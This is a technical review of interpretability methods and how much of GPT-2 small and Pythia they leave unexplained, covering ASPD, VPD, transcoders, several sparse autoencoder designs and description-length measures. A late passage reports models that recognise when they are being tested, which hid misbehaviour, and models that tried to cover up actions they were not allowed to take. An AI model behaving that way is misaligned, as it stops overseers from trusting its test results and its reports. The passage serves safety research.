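In September 2026, another method reached all of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, introduced activation-supported parameter decomposition, or ASPD, which ties each weight part to a feature in the residual stream. The part acts only when its feature is active:

output ≈ g₁(v₁·x)u₁ + g₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

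Here g is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. The features are trained to rebuild the residual stream, and the parts are trained to rebuild the matrix's output. GPT-2 small has six such matrices in each of its 12 layers, and Cao and colleagues gave each of the 72 matrices 6,144 parts, or 442,368 in total. About 32 parts per matrix are active on an average token, or roughly 2,300 across the model.

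ASPD drops both of VPD's main requirements. The parts don't have to add up to the original weights, and researchers needn't be able to remove the unneeded ones in any combination. This makes it closer to a transcoder for every matrix, and Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder is a special case of their formula. They left out VPD's requirements because adding them to that special case made most of its scores worse. They still think the removal requirement could be valuable, partly because it prevents features from splitting.

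The comparison covered one matrix, the first in GPT-2 small's first MLP layer. In one test, a judge model was given four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Another test deleted the parts that most affected a chosen SAE feature and measured how much of the resulting change was in that feature.

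| Method | Judge's accuracy | Share of the change on the chosen feature | Compared with deleting random parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 68% | 4.0% | 3.1 times |
| Transcoder | 54% | 4.9% | 3.0 times |
| VPD | 37% | 1.7% | 0.9 times |

ASPD's parts were easier to recognize, and deleting them was more precise than deleting random parts, but about 96% of the change was still in other features. The comparison may understate VPD's accuracy, which rose to 53% when Cao and colleagues ignored tokens on which a part had little importance, as Bushnaq and colleagues do. But it stayed close to chance on Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-8B, which suggests that VPD in its current form does not work well on larger models. However, Cao and colleagues trained these versions themselves, and better settings might improve the results.

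### Known IOI steps in the new parts

Cao and colleagues then used the parts for the whole model to look inside the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had described in terms of whole attention heads. They studied the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, and found parts that match several of the known steps:

- In a duplicate-token head, a part that responds mainly to "John" drives attention from the second "John" to the first, and another part writes a signal that a name has been repeated.
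- In an induction head, one part responds to names and another to tokens that follow names. Deleting this pair removed the head's induction pattern.
- In an S-inhibition head, parts that respond more strongly to repeated names receive signals from both of those heads. Deleting one pair of parts greatly weakened the head's attention to the second "John".

This goes beyond the original circuit, which identified what the heads do but not which weights within them do it. The deletions are good evidence for the attention steps, but for the connections between heads, Cao and colleagues rely mostly on estimates of how strongly one part affects another. These estimates leave out the rescaling step between layers.

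Some of the parts are also too broad to explain what the heads do. In the induction head, Cao and colleagues found a part for "token after a name", but the head would seem to need one for "token after John". In a name mover head, they found no part for "Mary", only parts that favour women's names and suppress men's. Those could produce the right answer in this sentence, but not in one about two women. Wang and colleagues had found that name movers promote the particular name they attend to, so these heads must be doing something more specific. Many other parts seem to respond to the same thing, such as tokens that follow names, and Cao and colleagues do not know why only a few of them matter. They suggest that dividing each matrix into more parts might reveal finer distinctions.

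Cao and colleagues train their parts to minimize the variance left unexplained, but they do not publish how much was left, or how much GPT-2 small's loss rises when all 72 sets of parts run together. The missing figures are the biggest gap for measuring how much of GPT-2 is still unexplained. The researchers have divided the whole model, apart from its embeddings, without showing how much of its behaviour the division preserves. Recovering parts of one well-known circuit does not settle the matter, because they knew which heads to examine and what to expect there.

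### Are transcoder latents just neurons?

A transcoder may leave less error than a set of neurons because it finds features that the neurons mix together, or because it learns patterns that the model does not use. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons can preserve a model's predictions better than a transcoder, which points to the second explanation, but this result depended on their learned matrix. Without the matrix, the neurons in Gemma 3 4B did worse than the transcoder on both measures. The matrix adds about 6.6 million numbers per layer for that model, and these are not an explanation either.

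Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the latents of 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with the MLPs' own neurons. Many latents were close copies of single neurons, reading from and writing to almost the same directions. In a layer two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, these copies made up 9% of one transcoder's dictionary but 64% of its latent activations. Across the transcoders, the copies' share of activations at that depth ranged from 38% to 83%. Copies were rare in early layers.

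The latents that copy neurons also seem to be the most trustworthy. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random initialization. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 had a close match in the other run, and more than three quarters of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 had a match, which is close to the layer's 20,480 neurons when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Most of the extra latents were therefore specific to one training run.

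Another test compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to tiny changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder scored about 0.3. The latents that copy neurons scored just as well on their own, while all the other latents together scored only 0.05. So latents can lower the reconstruction error without reproducing the computation it is supposed to measure.

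Transcoders still had advantages besides their lower reconstruction error. Their latents kept a clear meaning over a wider range of activation strengths, while neurons were about as easy to interpret only when strongly active. Transcoders were also much better at detecting specific two-word phrases such as "social security". The text that most strongly activated the chosen latent contained the right phrase 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never did. In one example, three neurons in Gemma 3 4B each responded to the colour red among other things, and the transcoder combined neurons into latents that responded only to red. Gemma Scope's transcoders also had higher replacement scores than neurons, although some other transcoders did not.

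Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test GPT-2 or Pythia, whose MLPs have a simpler design than those in the newer models. Their results strengthen the case for studying neurons directly but do not show how many latents in GPT-2's transcoders just reproduce individual neurons.

### Describing activations in prose

The methods discussed so far produce lists of parts that someone then has to describe. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead encodes each activation as text. It uses two language models, both made from the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a few paragraphs about it. The second receives only that text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the first model for text that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

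The Anthropic researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text that had produced each activation, after which the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance. Further training raised this to between 60% and 80% in three Claude models, leaving 20% to 40% unexplained. Comparing the unexplained share with an SAE's FVU is risky because the researchers rescaled every activation to the same length and used different models.

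The text can be wrong even when the reconstruction leaves little behind. For example, given a passage about a historical dynasty, the writing model may mention a king who does not appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually fit the theme of the passage, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The training objective requires only that the text be useful to the model that reads it, not that it be true or even readable. Starting from summaries and penalizing large changes in the writing model's output style help keep the text readable.

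Some descriptions capture information that the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet about a carrot with the word "rabbit", and the description of an earlier activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. When this change was strong enough, the model ended the couplet with a word such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

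This makes the method useful for forming hypotheses, which the researchers then check in other ways. Its drawback as an explanation is that it puts two more large networks between the activation and the reader. It would also need changes to work on GPT-2 small, which writes too poorly to describe its own activations, though a more capable model could perhaps learn to describe them.

### Building a more legible model

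Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by training a model to be easier to understand from the start. In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each component connects to few others. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) notes that this produces compact circuits people can inspect. The paper's own five-layer model, trained on simple children's stories, instead restricts the neurons, allowing only 8 of the 8,192 in each MLP layer to be active on a token.

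GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of 100 of these neurons and used them to predict which texts would activate each one. It was right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 further predictions, a circuit of at most 50 neurons gave the correct token at least 95% of the probability that the full model gave it. A model restricted to fewer active neurons must be wider to keep the same loss. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 requires MLP layers about 2.3 times as wide.

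None of this explains any more of GPT-2, because a new model can perform equally well and work quite differently. But a model with known parts can test the methods that researchers use on GPT-2, and one such test showed that a dictionary with almost no reconstruction error can still divide a layer into the wrong parts. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE and a transcoder on one layer of their model, giving each the correct number of latents and the correct number active at once. The transcoder's normalized error was only 1%, and the SAE's was 3.8%. Yet the average cosine similarity between the vectors that the neurons actually write and the closest learned vectors was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

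## Has the unexplained part shrunk as methods improved?

The unexplained part has shrunk somewhat in the few tests that hold everything else fixed. In Pythia-160M, three SAE designs from 2024 leave about 40% to 60% less of the loss unrecovered than the 2023 design, with a similar number of active latents. The results for the three newer designs are too close to rank. Researchers have measured GPT-2 small in ways that differ too much for the published figures to show a trend. Some changes that improved reconstruction also made individual latents harder to describe.

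### What changed between designs

The 2023 design uses ReLU and a penalty on the total size of the code. The penalty limits how many latents are active, but it also makes the active ones too weak. Suppose a latent points in exactly the right direction and its feature has a true strength of a. The SAE chooses the latent's strength c to minimize:

(a − c)² + αc

The best choice is c = a − α/2. If a is 2 and α is 1, the SAE sets the latent to 1.5, so even a perfect dictionary would leave an error.

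Five successors appeared in 2024. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) sorts such methods by whether they change the network's structure, activation function or training loss.

- Gated SAEs use one calculation to decide which latents are active and another to set their strengths, so the penalty no longer has to weaken them.
- TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep the k strongest latents on each token.
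- JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent and penalize the number of active latents, not their strength.
- BatchTopK SAEs keep an average of k latents per token across a batch, so a complicated token can have more than a simple one.
- Matryoshka SAEs train several nested dictionaries at once. The ones compared below choose their active latents as BatchTopK does.

A comparison of these six designs therefore covers only two dates, 2023 and 2024, which is very little for a trend.

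### Pythia-160M

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* provides the best comparison because it trained four of the six designs on the same layer and the same kind of text, with the same software. The paper studies training data and has no new design to promote, so there was little reason to tune one design more carefully than the others. The table shows its SAEs for layer 6, each trained on 500 million tokens. Absorption is a defect in the latents, explained in the next part, and lower scores are better.

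| Design | L0 (16,384 latents) | Loss recovered | Absorption | L0 (65,536 latents) | Loss recovered | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (2023) | 241 | 93.5% | 0.39 | 408 | 91.9% | 0.71 |
| Gated (2024) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| TopK (2024) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| JumpReLU (2024) | 217 | 96.0% | 0.03 | 410 | 96.8% | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK (2024) | 205 | 97.0% | 0.09 | 362 | 97.0% | 0.11 |
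| Matryoshka (2024) | 194 | 96.6% | 0.10 | 379 | 96.6% | 0.08 |

The dashes mark designs that the researchers did not train. Karvonen and colleagues trained all six designs on Pythia-160M, but at layer 8, so their results cannot fill the gaps. The table has no FVU column because the study measures reconstruction only by loss recovered.

The successors to the 2023 ReLU SAE design did better on every measure in the table. With the smaller dictionary, the ReLU SAE left 6.5% of the loss unrecovered and its successors left 3.0% to 4.0%, even though the ReLU SAE had more active latents than any of them. With the larger dictionary, the ReLU SAE left 8.1% and its successors left 3.0% to 3.4%. The successors also had less absorption. With the smaller dictionary, a language model using descriptions of their latents predicted where the latents would be active with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.81, compared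 with 0.73 for the ReLU SAE.

The differences among the three newer designs are too small to rank them. Each figure comes from a single training run, and changing the amount of training data can move a score by a similar amount or more. The ReLU SAE with 65,536 latents recovered 93.0% of the loss when trained on 50 million tokens, but 91.9% when trained on ten times as many.

L0 is also higher than it should be for a fair test of sparse descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues recommend comparing SAEs with an L0 between 20 and 200, the range in which earlier work found the most interpretable latents. The researchers set the two BatchTopK SAEs in the table to use 160 latents per token, but the SAEs used 205 and 362 in testing. (In Gemma 2 2B, the same setting gave 160 and 162.) Matching these SAEs by their settings instead of their measured L0 would mean comparing descriptions of very different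 lengths.

An improvement of five percentage points is large on this scale. With the invented losses used earlier, 3.30 nats for the intact model and 10.30 after ablation, leaving 8.1% unrecovered raises the loss by 0.57 nats, and leaving 3.0% raises it by 0.21. If β is 0.05, the spliced model goes from matching one trained with 4% of the original compute to matching one trained with 29%. If β is 0.1, it goes from 20% to 54%. The newer SAE is much better by this measure, but splicing it in is still equivalent to losing about half or more of the training compute.

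In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) made a similar estimate for the best SAEs then available. Extrapolating from published curves of loss against compute, Bushnaq concluded that inserting one SAE into the residual stream usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Bushnaq thought many people outside the field had missed this, partly because papers reported loss on a linear scale. Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on scaling SAEs, replied that loss recovered with a zero-ablation baseline "gives misleadingly big numbers". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that the right curve for a given model is hard to find, which may be one reason so few papers convert loss to compute.

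### GPT-2 small

Published results for GPT-2 small include old and new SAEs at about the same depth, but no study has put all the designs through one test. The closest figures are these:

| SAE | Layer | L0 | Rise in loss (nats) | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (Braun and colleagues, 2024) | 6 | 69 | 0.145 | – |
| Trained on predictions and later activations (Braun and colleagues, 2024) | 6 | 37 | 0.125 | – |
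| 64 active latents allowed (Delisle and Tan, 2026) | Middle | 64 | 0.081 | 0.4%, or 14% outside the dominant direction |
| OpenAI's public SAE (2024), measured by Delisle and Tan | Not matched | Not matched | – | 14.6% after rescaling |

The first two rows can be compared because the same researchers tested both SAEs in the same way, but both SAEs date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show a trend over the years. The figure in the third row is 44% lower than the one in the first, two years later, but the two groups used different test text and dictionary sizes, and the few tokens with enormous activations can change such figures a great deal. The FVU column is even less useful for tracking change, since 0.4% and 14.6% describe SAEs that do about equally well outside one direction.

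*Rational Sparse Autoencoder* compares matched pairs of SAEs and shows that the error in reconstructing activations could still fall in 2026, including on GPT-2 small. But these results cannot extend the table because no comparison links the pairs to the 2023 design.

### When a better reconstruction has worse latents

An SAE can lower its error by making its latents harder to describe. Feature absorption is the clearest example. Suppose a model represents both "mammal" and "pig". An SAE that represents them separately needs two active latents whenever the text mentions a pig. It can save one by adding the mammal direction to the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent inactive on pigs:

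mammal + pig → one latent with direction (mammal + pig)

The reconstruction is just as accurate, and the SAE can use the saved latent for something else. But the mammal latent now activates on mammals except pigs. If the SAE does the same for dogs, whales and a few other animals, there is no simple description of what the mammal latent still covers. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words beginning with S that is active on 95% of them and inactive on the rest for no apparent reason.

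FVU measures only reconstruction error, so it doesn't count the part of what is unexplained that absorption moves from that error into the descriptions. Absorption can even lower FVU, because the latents it saves can be used to reduce error elsewhere.

Matryoshka SAEs make absorption less rewarding. Their latents are in ordered groups, and training adds up the errors of several reconstructions:

loss = ‖x − SAE₁(x)‖² + ‖x − SAE₂(x)‖² + … + ‖x − SAE₅(x)‖²

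SAE₁ uses only the first group, SAE₂ the first two, and so on, with SAE₅ using the whole dictionary. In the SAEs with 65,536 latents above, the first group has 2,048. A group that small has room for "mammal" but perhaps not for "pig", so the mammal latent has to be active on pigs for SAE₁ to reconstruct them. The drawback is that the full dictionary is no longer trained only to minimize its own error.

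The trade-off is easiest to see in Gemma 2 2B, where *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* includes SAEs that all have an L0 between 80 and 83:

| Design | Loss recovered (16,384 latents) | Absorption | Loss recovered (65,536 latents) | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 0.14 | 99.0% | 0.27 |
| BatchTopK | 98.7% | 0.09 | 99.0% | 0.25 |
| Matryoshka | 98.5% | 0.01 | 98.7% | 0.02 |

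Making the dictionary four times as large improved reconstruction in every row. It also nearly doubled absorption in the JumpReLU SAEs and nearly tripled it in the BatchTopK SAEs, but hardly affected the Matryoshka SAEs. The larger Matryoshka SAE left 1.3% of the loss unrecovered, compared with 1.0% for the larger JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. Someone choosing by unrecovered loss alone would therefore pick one of the latter two and get far more latents that do not mean what they seem to.

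There can be a similar trade-off in the number of active latents, where having fewer makes the descriptions more accurate but the reconstruction worse. In Gemma 2 2B, a ReLU SAE with 1,290 active latents recovered 99.5% of the loss, and its descriptions had an accuracy of 0.71. One with 84 active latents recovered 96.4%, and its descriptions had an accuracy of 0.85. In Pythia-160M, however, the same change in the sparsity penalty made the reconstruction much worse and left the descriptions about as accurate as before.

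### Eight measures, several winners

Karvonen and colleagues built their benchmark because they doubted that error at a given L0 measured what researchers wanted from an SAE. They trained more than 200 SAEs and scored them on eight measures. One measure, RAVEL, replaces some latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still answers that people there speak French. Another, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to guess people's professions partly from their gender. The researchers remove a few gender-related latents and check whether the classifier gets better at recognizing professions.

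Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B did best on five of the eight measures but slightly worse than other designs on reconstruction. Their lead in separating concepts grew with dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that better reconstruction does not reliably make an SAE more useful. They acknowledge that simpler methods without SAEs do better on several of the tasks.

The ranking does not fully hold for Pythia-160M. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* tested spurious correlation removal by removing 20 latents from SAEs with 65,536. The table shows the scores, where a negative score means that the classifier got worse.

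| Design | Gemma 2 2B | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| BatchTopK | 0.20 | −0.27 |
| Matryoshka | 0.35 | −0.39 |

The oldest of these three designs scored highest on Pythia-160M and lowest on Gemma 2 2B. The Pythia scores may be unreliable, since the score of another BatchTopK SAE fell from 0.23 to −0.06 as its training data increased. Even so, the large advantage of Matryoshka SAEs in Gemma is not evidence that they separate concepts better in Pythia.

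A newer design may avoid the conflict between reconstruction and absorption. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) arrange latents in a tree, where a latent can be active only if its parent is. "Pig" then cannot replace "mammal", because it can be active only when "mammal" is. They report a lower reconstruction error than TopK SAEs and results comparable to Matryoshka SAEs on the other measures.

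Cao and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual test for whether an SAE has learned such a hierarchy, which checks only whether the parent is active whenever the child is. One latent for words such as "today" and "morning" passed as the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" because it was also faintly active on those political words. Another latent was active on a fifth of all tokens, had no clear meaning, and passed as the parent of many others. They therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept. Under this stricter test, earlier SAEs had learned less of a hierarchy than the usual test suggested.

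### Is the remainder shrinking?

The Pythia table supports this reading for one step, from the 2023 design to the 2024 designs. The later designs recover more of the loss without more active latents, larger dictionaries or worse descriptions. The gain does not appear to be an artefact of the baseline, since all the SAEs in the table were tested on the same layer of the same model, with the same ablation.

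The table can't be used to estimate a rate of improvement, because the successors came out within a year of each other and their scores are nearly the same. *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* and *Tree SAE* suggest that designs were still improving in 2026, but neither gives a result that fits in the table. Each measurement also covers only one layer. If errors compound across layers, as they do with transcoders, halving the error at one layer might not halve the damage when SAEs replace the activations at every layer.

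### Is it falling towards a floor?

At first, the table seems to show a limit on how far the unexplained part can shrink. Three different designs recovered between 96% and 97%. BatchTopK recovered 97.0% with both dictionaries, although the larger one had four times as many latents and 77% more active latents.

But this plateau must come from something about the training or the test, not from a limit on what a dictionary can express. The residual stream of Pythia-160M has 768 numbers, so a dictionary with 1,536 latents, one for the positive and one for the negative values of each number, could rebuild any activation perfectly with at most 768 latents active. In the same experiments, a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents had 1,145 active on an average token but recovered only 96.9%. The same SAE recovered 98.0% when the researchers trained it on a twentieth of the data.

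The penalty that weakens active latents explains part of this for ReLU SAEs. Another cause could affect every design. The researchers excluded from the training data any activation more than ten times as long as a reference length, but Pythia-160M produces very large activations on a few tokens, and its attention heads use them. If the test replaced those activations too, every SAE would do badly on them, however good its dictionary. This is a guess, but it would fit the results for Gemma 2 2B, where ReLU SAEs with a very high L0 recover more than 99%.

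Better evidence for a floor comes from experiments in which the error leveled off as dictionary size increased. Examples are the constant that Gao and colleagues fitted for GPT-4 and the flat nonlinear error in two layers of Gemma 2. Google DeepMind's interpretability team also wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) that the error of dictionary methods "shows no signs of going away". In a footnote, the team adds that larger SAEs capture new concepts that were previously part of the error. Both can be true if each enlargement recovers a few more concepts and the total error falls very slowly.

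A floor for one design also doesn't apply to all sparse dictionaries. The floor for the 2023 design, the ReLU SAE, was set partly by the penalty in its training loss, and the 2024 designs went below it. Someone who fitted a curve to ReLU SAEs of increasing size in 2023 could have mistaken a fault in that loss for a property of the model.

### Does each method change the question?

The unexplained part has shrunk in one sense, but which design leaves the least unexplained depends on which measure counts as explanation. BatchTopK does best on loss recovered in the Pythia table. JumpReLU has the least absorption with the smaller dictionary, and Matryoshka has the least with the larger one. ReLU scores above both BatchTopK and Matryoshka on spurious correlation removal.

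The problem is worse for methods that do not use SAEs. Cammarata contrasts studying a network's own neurons and circuits with starting from hypothetical features and training a second network to extract them. Neurons are part of the model, so they leave no reconstruction error. They would have scored an FVU of 0% and a loss recovered of 100% in any year, including 2023, when almost nobody could describe them. Everything left unexplained is what the descriptions of the neurons miss. VPD and ASPD split up the weights, which leaves other kinds of remainder that also don't belong in a table of SAEs.

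Tests also become harder as a field improves. Leo Gao makes this point in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a late-2025 post that gives a personal view, not OpenAI's. Gao says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so they have to use weaker ones for now. Progress would then mean moving to stronger tests over time. One such test would replace a model's activations with values predicted from written descriptions and check that the model still works. Tigges and colleagues have now tried this on single neurons. If researchers keep raising the standard, published scores could stay level for years while understanding improves.

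Changing the measure makes some comparisons meaningless, but it does not affect those that keep the measure fixed. For example, ReLU SAEs leave more of Pythia-160M's loss unrecovered than BatchTopK SAEs do. The general question of whether people understand more of GPT-2 than they did in 2023 has no single numerical answer. For SAEs at one layer, the evidence favours a real but limited improvement, and it is too thin to establish a level below which the unexplained part cannot fall.

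### Less work on old models

A flat line could also mean that few people have been trying to lower it. Researchers still use GPT-2 small and Pythia often, but mostly to test a new method with little compute or compare it with an older one, rather than in a sustained attempt to explain as much of the model as possible. Since 2025, two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from the goal of explaining whole networks.

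Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and helped develop several of the designs above. In its December 2025 post, the team describes turning from complete reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judging methods by results on concrete tasks. It writes that it learned little from improving reconstruction at a given L0, because nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what lower error would let people do. It learned more from testing methods on tasks. For example, it had expected classifiers built from a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not. SAEs were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

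One of the team's main examples is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognizing when it was being tested. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better. A very incomplete understanding of the model was enough for this test, so the remaining error seems less urgent.

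Anthropic's interpretability team has since described a similar change. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had long aimed to understand models' mechanisms fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year, it has given more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalize. Lindsey's reasons mostly concern new models. Some have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and this behavior needs to be explained. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what it writes may reveal less about it.

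Neither GPT-2 nor Pythia does any of this, so a team with these priorities has little reason to study them. If the team judges its methods by concrete tasks, it may not publish an FVU at all. We would therefore expect few recent figures for old models whether or not there was more left to explain.

Leo Gao argues for continuing to pursue the more ambitious goal of full understanding. In Gao's view, it would help distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour, much as a debugger reveals more about a faulty program than printed messages do. It may also stay useful when future systems differ from present ones. As evidence of progress, Gao compares the IOI circuit with circuits from OpenAI's models whose weights are mostly zero. The IOI circuit's 26 heads contain 1,664 channels (64 in each head), and the account leaves out the MLPs. The newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly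 similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also pass a somewhat harder test, in which everything outside the circuit is set to its average over the training text rather than over sentences from the task.

This progress does not shrink the unexplained part of GPT-2, because the simpler circuits are in models that OpenAI trained for the purpose. Gao guesses that the approach could extend to existing models, for instance by connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one on a narrow range of text. Until someone does that, researchers can get much better at understanding networks in general without changing the figures for GPT-2. Gao also points out that researchers have little incentive to write a paper that meets a stricter test but finds a circuit no more impressive than earlier ones, so they may neglect the work that would show whether understanding has improved.

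Differences in effort can also make progress look faster than it is, because people who propose a method usually tune it more carefully than the older methods they compare it with. Training old and new SAEs in directly comparable ways would reduce this bias. Karvonen and colleagues recommend such comparisons over a range of L0 values, but for a different reason. Many scores depend strongly on L0, so an apparent gain at one value may not be genuine.

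Lack of effort cannot explain every flat result. Engels and colleagues found that nonlinear error stayed level as dictionaries grew. They compared SAEs that had already been trained at larger sizes, so changes in the field's priorities do not affect this finding. But the finding covers only one kind of dictionary and does not show what a different method might achieve.

To find out whether the flat line comes from neglect or a limit, researchers could tune the 2023 design, the 2024 designs and the newest ones equally generously on GPT-2 small, then compare them all on the same test of reconstruction, absorption and descriptions. If the newest designs did better, the flat line would have come from neglect. If all the designs levelled off at the same error, a limit shared by sparse dictionaries would become much more likely. GPT-2 small and the SAEs are small enough for a university group to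 run this experiment.

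## Would some of it resist any short explanation?

Some of a language model would probably resist any short explanation, because it stores many arbitrary facts, and no theory can shorten a list of arbitrary facts much. But nobody has measured how much of GPT-2 or Pythia resists short explanation, and failing to find a short explanation does not prove that none exists.

A part of GPT-2 that nobody can explain today may have a short explanation that hasn't been found, or it may have none. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants, whereas reproducing a phone book takes nearly the whole list, even though it looks more orderly. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and no algorithm can calculate it in general. Finding a short program proves that a short description exists, but years of failing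 to find one may only mean that people tried the wrong approaches.

### How much GPT-2 small could have memorized

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated how much a model can store by training small models on random text. The models had GPT-2's architecture and between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The researchers drew each token at random from 2,048 options, so a token carried exactly 11 bits of information and a 64-token passage carried 704. A model can predict such text better than chance only by memorizing it:

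bits memorized = bits in the text − bits needed to encode the text with the model's help

As the training set grew, this quantity rose and then levelled off at what the researchers take to be the model's capacity. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in models trained with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 in models trained with 32-bit numbers. Their summary figure is about 3.6. For GPT-2 small, that gives:

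124 million × 3.6 bits ≈ 446 million bits ≈ 56 megabytes

Fifty-six megabytes is roughly the size of 110 novels stored as plain text. If GPT-2 small had filled that space with random strings, no explanation much shorter than that could reproduce them all.

But GPT-2 learned from real text, so 56 megabytes is an illustration from the upper end of the range, not a measurement. Real text has patterns, and learning them improves predictions on far more text than memorizing passages does. When Morris and colleagues trained models on web text, the models memorized less about particular passages once the training set was large enough. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of text come to roughly ten billion tokens, so 446 million bits would allow less than a twentieth of a bit per token. They also trained models of GPT-2 small's size on 13.6 million short passages, probably less than a tenth as much text as GPT-2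 saw. Using a model's loss on a passage to guess whether the passage was in its training set worked barely better than chance. Passages that appeared many times in GPT-2's training text may be an exception.

The capacity estimate is uncertain. Morris and colleagues call it a lower bound because the models might have stored more with better training. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured stored knowledge instead of random strings and found about 2 bits per parameter, which would be 31 megabytes for GPT-2 small.

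### Description length as a standard

Counting bits also gives a way to judge explanations. An explanation earns credit only if it is shorter than what it explains, after adding the cost of correcting its mistakes:

description length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections

A list of every output needs no corrections but saves nothing. A single vague sentence is short but leaves almost everything to the corrections.

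Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to a public SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Someone who already has the dictionary needs to know only which latents are active and how strongly:

65 latents × (7 bits for the strength + 14.6 bits to pick one of 25,000) ≈ 1,405 bits per token

Sending the activation's 768 numbers directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. The dictionary has to be sent too, but if it is also sent at 7 bits per number, the bits it saves would offset its size after about 34,000 tokens.

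The comparison favours the SAE because it leaves out the corrections, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge. This SAE explains 93% of the variance. If the remaining error is spread evenly over the 768 numbers, a rough calculation suggests that each correction needs only about 1.9 bits fewer than the original number. The corrections would then take about 3,900 bits, bringing the total to about 5,300, hardly less than the 5,376 bits for the original numbers. Nearly all of the saving would therefore come from dropping the error. This doesn't matter if the model makes no use of what was dropped, but the evidence from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 suggests that models use at least some of it.

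Description length penalizes a dictionary with a latent for every possible activation, because picking the right one from all possible 128-token passages takes 1,999 bits. (The published total is 13,993 bits, apparently because Ayonrinde and colleagues multiplied by the 7 bits for strength instead of adding them, as their formula does.) Ayonrinde and colleagues also compared SAEs with the same error on images of handwritten digits. The one with the shortest description had latents for pen strokes, while sparser ones had latents that resembled whole digits.

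To count as short, an explanation of GPT-2 probably has to be much shorter than the model's file. GPT-2 small's parameters take up 496 megabytes at 32 bits each, but many different settings of a network's parameters give almost the same behaviour. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) extends description length to networks with this redundancy and relates it to the local learning coefficient, a measure of model complexity that accounts for the redundancy.

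A short description of a model's activations or weights may not be a short description of what the model computes. Bushnaq and colleagues make this point about their own method, VPD, which keeps down the number of weight parts needed on each token. But people want a short account of the calculation those parts perform together, and Bushnaq and colleagues have no general measure of how simple a part's computation is. Until someone develops one, it will be hard to state in bits how much of GPT-2's computation is unexplained.

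### Counting surprises

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes a related standard called surprise accounting:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly calling a coin toss has 1 bit of surprise. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* analyzes an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 inputs.

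| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

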